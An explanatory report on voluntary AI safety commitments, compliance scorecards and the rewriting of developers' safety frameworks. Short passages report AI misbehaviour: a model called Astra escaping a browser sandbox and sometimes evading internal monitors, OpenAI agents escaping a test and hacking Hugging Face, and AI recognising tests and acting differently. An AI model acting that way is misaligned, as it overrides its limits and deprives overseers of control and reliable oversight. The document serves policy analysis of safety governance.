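# Consequences of non-compliance with voluntary AI safety commitments

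## What the commitments say and what counts as breaking them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish what they find and, in some cases, stop building a model they cannot make safe. The promises themselves carry no penalty for breaking them. Governments began collecting them in 2023 as a stopgap until legislation arrived. Since then, people have asked how far developers keep them, whether widespread breach would lead to disorder or to a loss of human control over AI, and what binding enforcement (legal duties backed by inspection, orders or penalties) would change. The answers depend on the wording of the promises, which is narrower in places than most people assume and in other places too vague to break.

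### The promises made to governments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. Signatories agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model), reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two commitments are looser. They are to prioritise research on societal risks such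 as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer. These are harder to check than whether a report was published, because it is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had failed to prioritise something.

The duties are also limited by which models they cover. The July commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the signatory's own best model. Read strictly, a July signatory could release a model slightly weaker than the market leader without reporting on it, while a September signatory had to report on any release more powerful than its own previous best.

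The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The prospect of regulation was the closest thing to a sanction in the arrangement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the government created no mechanism to monitor implementation, and that only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything.

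The British and South Korean governments went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories: all seven companies from the first White House round, Cohere and IBM from the second, and newcomers xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax signed later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would use the framework to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them, and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. The text also covers models that only match the most advanced ones, which closes the gap in the White House wording.

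The text also has weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds, though with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A company may withhold details if publishing them would expose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Its approach "may evolve" if it publicly explains why.

The G7 countries asked less of companies. Their 2023 Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct with 11 actions, and in February 2025 the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow it. At the launch, 13 companies pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). By May 2026, CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a tracker kept by a policy research group,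 counted 25 published reports. The OECD (2026) then launched a simpler version, which more than 50 organisations pledged to use, including OpenAI, Microsoft, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Taking part earns no certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes. Because the pledge is only to report, a company that candidly reports weak practices has still fully kept it.

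### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when the evaluation nonprofit METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The commitments are conditional on what a model can do. A developer picks the dangers it will watch for, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, it defines a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The developer then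 tests its models, ideally during training as well as before release, and tries hard to draw out everything they can do, since a weak test would miss that a model had reached the threshold. If a model does reach it, the developer must tighten the security of the model's weights and add protections against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The developer must stop if these safeguards are not ready.

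Some frameworks include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models when safeguards are inadequate. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it reviewed and conditions for halting development in eight.

OpenAI went through most of the sequence in the summer of 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model still in development. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did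 not yet meet stricter security controls, and kept testing. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the Critical threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

In this case the framework worked roughly as written, with some qualifications. Part of the delay came from a two-week pause in some training that OpenAI had already begun after its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that did not involve Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company conceded that it needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework. OpenAI also wrote the threshold itself and, under the framework, was the only judge of whether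 the safeguards were good enough. Another judge might have waited longer, since OpenAI's release-day *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, one of the safeguards, when testers asked it to.

Some promises also depend on what rivals do. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced a pledge that had held regardless of competitors, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and it does not yet match them. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Conditions about competitors make a breach much harder to establish, because whether one occurred depends on what Anthropic believed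 about other companies at the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met.

### Kept, late, hollow, broken, rewritten

In the simplest case, a company keeps its promise. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026).

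Companies fulfil other commitments late. A month after the Paris summit, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the Seoul signatories have published. xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version was on the list by December.

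A company can also follow the wording of a commitment without serving its purpose. The White House signatories promised to reward outsiders for finding weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors". A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta that technically qualified but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to drop its safety rules. Compliance in form only is the category most open to dispute, because someone has to decide what the commitment's purpose was.

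Outright failure is easier to spot. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list still included no published framework from six signatories of the Seoul commitments: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

A company can also rewrite a commitment before it falls due. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered levels and had committed to defining the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, before its first model at level 3, arguing that dangerous abilities do not come in neat steps and that it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

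A company may have a good reason for rewriting a commitment. Seoul signatories are free to change their approach if they explain why, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of a later and larger rewrite from the research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow. But a developer that rewrote every promise the week before it took effect would have a perfect compliance record. Rewriting therefore needs its own column, "retreat", separate from non-compliance. Non-compliance covers failing to do what was promised, doing it late, and doing it only in form.

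A single episode can fall into more than one category. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed, and its remedy included lengthening the interval to six months. The episode involved both a missed deadline and a rule change, though the lapse was trivial and the company reported it unprompted.

Whether a company has broken a commitment also depends on which ones it signed. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. It had made no promises to the White House, so Fortune (2025) had to judge the release against the Seoul text.

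Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept some of their promises. A company with strong security for its model weights has good reason not to describe it, and a company with weak security has even more reason, so the two look alike from outside. Red-teaming has a similar problem, because companies announce that they did it but often disclose little about what the testers tried or found. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies had published, and acknowledge that a company may have met a commitment without leaving public evidence. Silence in these cases is a failure of transparency, but it is not proof of a breach. Counting it as a breach would overstate non-compliance, while counting every announcement as compliance would understate it.

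### Two kinds of disorder, and loss of control

People who warn that broken commitments will end in disorder may mean either of two quite different things.

One consequence of non-compliance is the collapse of mutual restraint among developers. Each company holds back partly because it expects the others to, and once enough of them stop, the rest are no longer willing to accept the disadvantages of restraint. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to act alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten commitments as an excuse to weaken their own.

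The other is widespread disruption of public life, such as attacks that shut down power or hospitals, or what Anthropic's policy calls "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Loss of control is a different situation, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face acted outside the bounds OpenAI had set for them, but this did not meet the definition because the company could still halt its systems and rebuild the safeguards.

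Broken commitments, catastrophic misuse and loss of control can each happen without the others. Every developer could abandon its safety framework, and the public might notice nothing for years. A criminal could black out a city using a model that followed its instructions exactly. The first loss of control could happen at a company that had kept all its commitments, if they covered the wrong danger or the tests missed it. Anyone who argues that broken commitments lead to catastrophe therefore has to supply the steps in between, with evidence for each.

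### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

The different kinds of evidence barely overlap. Scorecards, which grade companies against their promises, mostly measure disclosure. They provide some evidence of whether developers comply, subject to the blind spot just described, but little about what happens afterwards. They also cannot show that a promise changed a company's behavior, because the companies that sign may be the ones that already red-teamed their models and published reports. This selection effect would make the commitments look more effective than they are.

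Formal models of AI races address consequences. A theorist specifies what each developer gains from speed and risks from carelessness, then works out when developers would remain cautious. The conclusions depend on these assumptions, and nobody has yet measured most of the quantities involved.

Older industries have run voluntary safety programmes for years and kept records of accidents and pollution, so researchers can compare outcomes at firms that joined with outcomes at firms that did not. AI has no comparable record, and these comparisons are the best available guide to what enforcement adds. They are an imperfect guide because AI systems, unlike chemical plants, can become more capable between inspections and can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

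## Scorecards of AI companies' compliance

Wang and colleagues ran the fullest check of companies against promises they made to a government, using the White House commitments. The eight commitments are worded too loosely to be marked as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim phrase from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits access to staff who need it. They then read what all 16 signatories had published up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own documents showed it had met. They left out leaks and press reports so that each company would control its own score.

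Two of the researchers scored the whole grid separately and agreed on 363 cells, or 75.6%. The team settled the other 117 by discussion. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, although the researchers call it substantial. Slightly more than half of the final scores are ones, so two people giving out points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The two scorers were roughly halfway between that level and full agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, which seems right. For example, on the indicator for protecting children, Meta got the point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

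### Who scored well on the White House commitments

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Apple earned only four points, and all 16 companies earned two of them, one for belonging to a forum that shares information and one for reporting what their models can do. Apple was the last to sign, so it had much less time than the others to produce evidence.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Signing early also appears to matter, as the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

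These two gaps overlap almost entirely, though, because the Forum's members are six of the seven early signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, which is below the average for the companies that signed later. One company is weak evidence, but its score gives no reason to think that signing early had any effect by itself. Forum membership also earned companies most of the points for sharing information about risks, but that is one indicator in 30 and cannot explain a gap of 34 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores are due more to those existing practices than to signing.

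The published averages are inconsistent. Different versions of the abstract give the overall mean as 52%, 53% or 54%, and the mean for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The published grid contains 256 points out of 480 (53.3%) overall and 11 out of 48 (22.9%) for weight security. Three of those 11 points belong to Palantir, which contradicts three statements in the text: that Palantir got no points for weight security, that no company got full marks, and that only Anthropic had an insider-threat programme. Without Palantir's three points, weight security comes to 8 out of 48, or 17%, and Palantir's total drops to the 36.7% reported in the text. The 17% is almost certainly right, and the overall mean should be 52.7%, or slightly lower, since the text and grid also differ by one point on Scale AI.

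A bigger problem is that companies could earn points for doing nothing. The highest average by far, 92%, is for watermarking or otherwise marking AI-generated images and sound. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks because they make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues disclose this, and the companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, with only Apple scoring zero. If the watermarking indicators are left out for the eight companies with nothing to mark, the average across all companies and indicators falls to 50%. Weight security has the opposite flaw, because some signatories could lose points even though they largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

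The scores for public reporting are the best measure of compliance because the companies had promised to publish, so failing to publish counts as breaking the commitment. The average score was 64%. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. The other 11 had also committed to publishing evaluations, but the researchers found none for their flagship models by the end of 2024. Some of the 11 could argue that their flagship model was not powerful enough to be covered.

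### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because companies mainly promised to publish a document by a deadline. Of the 20 signatories on METR's December 2025 list, twelve (60%) had published a framework as promised, and six had not. The other two had published something else. IBM had released a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. An earlier version of the list had Nvidia among the companies without a framework, so at least one company published its framework late.

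Two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI), had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers only some of the signatories. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to supply one to the EU's AI Office. However, it promised in Seoul to publish one.

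Counting published frameworks is a weak test of compliance. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none, although setting thresholds for intolerable risk was a central part of the Seoul promise and capability thresholds are the usual way to do it. A company can also stay on the list while rewriting its framework. METR's *Published company policies*, the current form of the list, includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. METR says that including a policy does not mean it endorses the policy's substance.

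### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the content of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

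The scores are low partly because of the standard used. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, and aviation has had decades to work out how to manage risk. Their comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, because a framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Some of the frameworks' weakest areas affect whether anyone can detect non-compliance. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it very hard to show that a company has broken its commitments. Anthropic's framework was the most specific, so it also gave critics the most to hold against the company.

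Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the companies' frameworks and took it at face value. xAI got 16% for a framework that commits it to sharing evaluation results, even though it released Grok 4 without a system card. Meta (21%) scored just above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's wording is firmer. Broader assessments that also count research and system cards put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42 write its framework. They disclose the connection and publish their reasoning for every score, but readers may still want to discount G42's result a little.

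### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on much more than their promises. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, including "current harms", which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Each company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

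| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
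| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The grades are expert opinion. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought a company was mediocre or that some graded it high and others low.

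A more basic limitation of the index as a measure of compliance is that it can give the same grade to a company that broke a promise and one that never made it. Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for safety frameworks, but Mistral had promised to publish one and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Reviewers even gave some credit for signing. Several indicators concern things that no company in the table had promised the White House or the Seoul summit, such as limits on military work or support for a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

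Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, four got a lower overall grade and one got a higher grade. The reviewers complained in part that leading developers had weakened their pause commitments. But the institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one. A company's grade could therefore fall without any change in its behavior.

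Mistral objects that the whole approach penalises open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and modify. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios) reports Mistral's argument that its customers decide how to fine-tune the models and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from training away its safeguards, which is close to impossible once they have the weights. But it does not excuse Mistral's lack of a framework. Meta published one while its flagship model was open, and a company that releases weights can still write down which risks it would refuse to take.

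The institute's position also gives reason to suspect bias. Axios noted that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that prominent members of its panel share that concern. This probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the order of the companies. Wang and colleagues, using fixed yes-or-no questions, also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google highest, and Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. Whether the best company in the industry deserves a C+ or a B+ depends on what one considers adequate safety, and the panel's standard is stricter than most companies' would be.

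The agreement between the scorecards should not count for too much, because they are not fully independent. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Future of Life Institute's grades on safety frameworks, although the reviewers did their own grading. The White House scorecard's method is modelled on Stanford's transparency index, and two of the scorecard's four researchers also work on the index.

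### Openness is not compliance

The transparency index ranks companies very differently from the White House scorecard, although the two have common origins. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their training data, computing power, models and how people use those models. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample, which had done well on the White House commitments, all scored in the middle.

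IBM's results vary across these measures. It is the most transparent company on this index and roughly average on the White House commitments, but it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. These measures cover different practices, so a company can describe its training data in detail without stating when it would stop building a dangerous model.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that submitted their own reports, but in 2025 they had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13. Companies that prepared reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to prepare one. Some of the drop also reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli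 developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

### Reading a zero

All these scorers have to decide how to treat companies that disclose nothing, and their approaches differ. Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies zero on weight security. The Future of Life Institute left the practice out of its index because it judged that companies disclose too little about how they protect their weights. Neither choice shows whether the weights are safe, and a zero does not prove a breach. A decent argument for the zero is that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators with public documents, so companies can evidently describe some of their security without helping thieves.

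Unverified claims, by contrast, can raise scores. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Relying on Anthropic's survey answer, it records in its entry on the Seoul commitments that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework. Wang and colleagues were stricter about bare assertions. They gave Salesforce no point for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, because the company cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered its AI systems. But they checked only documents, so a company that described a red-teaming exercise well would have got the point even if the exercise was a formality.

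Because the errors run in both directions, the true rate of compliance with the White House commitments could be above or below 53%. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that writes more in its framework is also more careful.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even accurate scores would not show what a company would have done without its commitment. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require a report after six months, partly to clarify what companies had changed because of the commitments.

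Comparing signatories with non-signatories also reveals little about the effect of signing. In the Future of Life Institute index, the seven Seoul signatories range from Anthropic's 2.66 to Mistral's 0.33, and the two non-signatories fall within that range. One of them, Alibaba Cloud, scored higher than the signatories xAI and Mistral. But two non-signatories, both Chinese and under a different regulatory system, are far too few to estimate the effect of signing.

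The growing number of safety frameworks is the best hint that a promise mattered. METR compared three in its first review in August 2024, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Some developers, including Anthropic, had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there cannot explain why they wrote one. The companies that followed may have been responding to the public deadline or to approaching laws in Europe and California that would require frameworks anyway, and the count cannot separate the two.

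Companies have also disclosed more without having promised anything. When the transparency index's researchers asked developers for reports in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. The researchers used only a questionnaire and the prospect of a published ranking, and much of the improvement had disappeared by the next edition.

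## Case records of promises kept, broken and rewritten

A score records whether a company had kept a promise on one date. Companies also publish successive versions of their policies and usually explain the changes, so these dated documents show what happened when a promise became harder to keep. Anthropic has the longest record of this kind, and it includes the most disputed rewrite of any safety framework.

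### Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version applied this promise to ASL-3, the level of safeguards Anthropic was about to need. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, the next level up.

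The commitment included an exception from the start, and Anthropic later broadened it. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI recounts that the second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By May 2025 the clause was in a footnote. Using it would require Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

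Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pause commitment with two lists, one of measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do and one of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The first list includes keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and publishing both a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". The more demanding measures went onto the industry list, including security roughly at SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research institute RAND, which would protect model weights against theft by most state attackers. Anthropic also no longer promises that once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, the company will write a full case that it has contained the risks from misaligned models.

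Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on competitors and covers only models that cross its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research. Version 3.0 did not include the statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Anthropic added it in April, five weeks later, and described the change as mostly a clarification.

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that a company that stopped alone could leave the world less safe, because careless rivals would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen and that it was preparing for it. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory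 trial did not settle whether the risk was high. Stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for asking anyone else to stop.

GovAI describes another problem with the old rules, which gave a company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so meant paying for very costly safeguards or halting work.

Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible" to show that one company could not meet the higher standards alone, but the level it moved to the industry list is SL4. (The old policy did warn that the most advanced models might need more than SL4.) Anthropic's central argument also depends on the premise that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it, and nobody outside the company can check that. Any leading developer can believe this about itself,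 and if they all act on it, none of them will ever stop. However, a pause by one company with close rivals might well gain very little time, and critics have not shown otherwise.

Critics of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy object mostly on grounds of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he asks. GovAI argues that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to solve the coordination problem, whereas a report that admits unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have that effect. It adds that if coordination is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.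 Even so, GovAI came to view the rewrite more favourably than it did at first, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

Under the definitions used here, the episode is a retreat. Anthropic published the new terms by the date they took effect, and it had not announced that any model required a pause under the old ones. People who call it a breach are judging Anthropic by the promise as they understood it, and they have some reason to. GovAI observes that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct it, so the company benefited from a firmer promise than the one it had written.

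### Competitor-contingent clauses elsewhere

Anthropic was one of several developers to make its safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done so in some form by April 2025.

| Framework | Condition about rivals | What follows | Duty to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | It may not adopt its own | None stated |
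| Meta, February 2025 | People can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere | The model does not "uniquely enable" the harm, so it stays below the threshold | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards | Must announce the change |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk |
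| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | It must delay until its own safeguards are adequate | Must explain in a Risk Report if rivals' conduct helped justify going ahead |

OpenAI's clause in the *Preparedness Framework* for lowering its requirements is the most carefully restricted. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also has to wait for the rival's release, whereas Anthropic's old footnote let Anthropic act on a forecast. But a promise to stay ahead of a careless rival rules out very little, so the main constraint is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

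Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, a year before Anthropic did the same. It named no event that would release it from them, so an outsider could not tell whether it had released itself. Meta's framework has no such release because its threshold already compares Meta's model with rivals' models. If a rival releases a model that gives an attacker the same help, Meta's model can fall below the threshold without any change to the framework's text.

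GovAI points out that the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy reverses the starting point. Under the older clauses, a developer begins with strict requirements and may relax them if others behave badly. Anthropic now begins with looser requirements and tightens them if others behave well or if it is far enough ahead. The change matters most when a developer cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Under the old footnote, it would have stayed strict, but under the new terms it has no duty to delay.

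### Late documents and missing computing power

The clearest failures involve much smaller promises than a pause, with one exception. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the work. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was integrating the work into its wider research.

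On that evidence OpenAI broke the promise, though the evidence comes largely from former staff and unnamed sources. OpenAI never published how much computing power 20% represented or how it would count what it used, which makes the promise almost impossible to audit even though it contains a number. The four years also run until July 2027. Because AI companies have expanded so quickly, a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023 is small today, and the company may since have used that much on alignment without anyone keeping count.

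Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better documented. The company released the model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of its app within days, but published a model card only on 16 April. Google had promised the White House a report on each significant new model. It said the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available, which happened in June. The card was therefore early by Google's interpretation, but it is more natural to count from the March release and consider it three weeks late, because the risk to the public depends on who can use a model rather than on what the company calls the release.

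OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one. It is unclear whether this broke OpenAI's promise to the White House, which covered models more powerful than the industry's best. If that means the best of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was covered, since it was clearly better than the original GPT-4. If it means the best at the time of release, OpenAI had a fair defence, because stronger models were already on sale. The exemption is still awkward, since a model behind the frontier can be widely used.

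xAI has less of a defence for its overdue safety framework. It published the final version on 20 August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline and six months after the one it had accepted in Seoul. Both Google's card and xAI's framework count as non-compliance through lateness, but the consequences differed. Google's users lacked a safety report for three weeks, whereas xAI released Grok 4 in the gap, before it had a final policy for deciding whether such a model was safe to release.

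### Promises kept at a cost

Anthropic kept a promise in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, and its policy required it to treat a model it could not clear as if it had crossed the threshold. To comply, Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights and built classifiers, separate AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these filters and that it managed the whole upgrade at "reasonable costs" to its operations.

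Anthropic met its security standard, but it had narrowed that standard eight days before the release. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, which the policy defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing justifies some suspicion.

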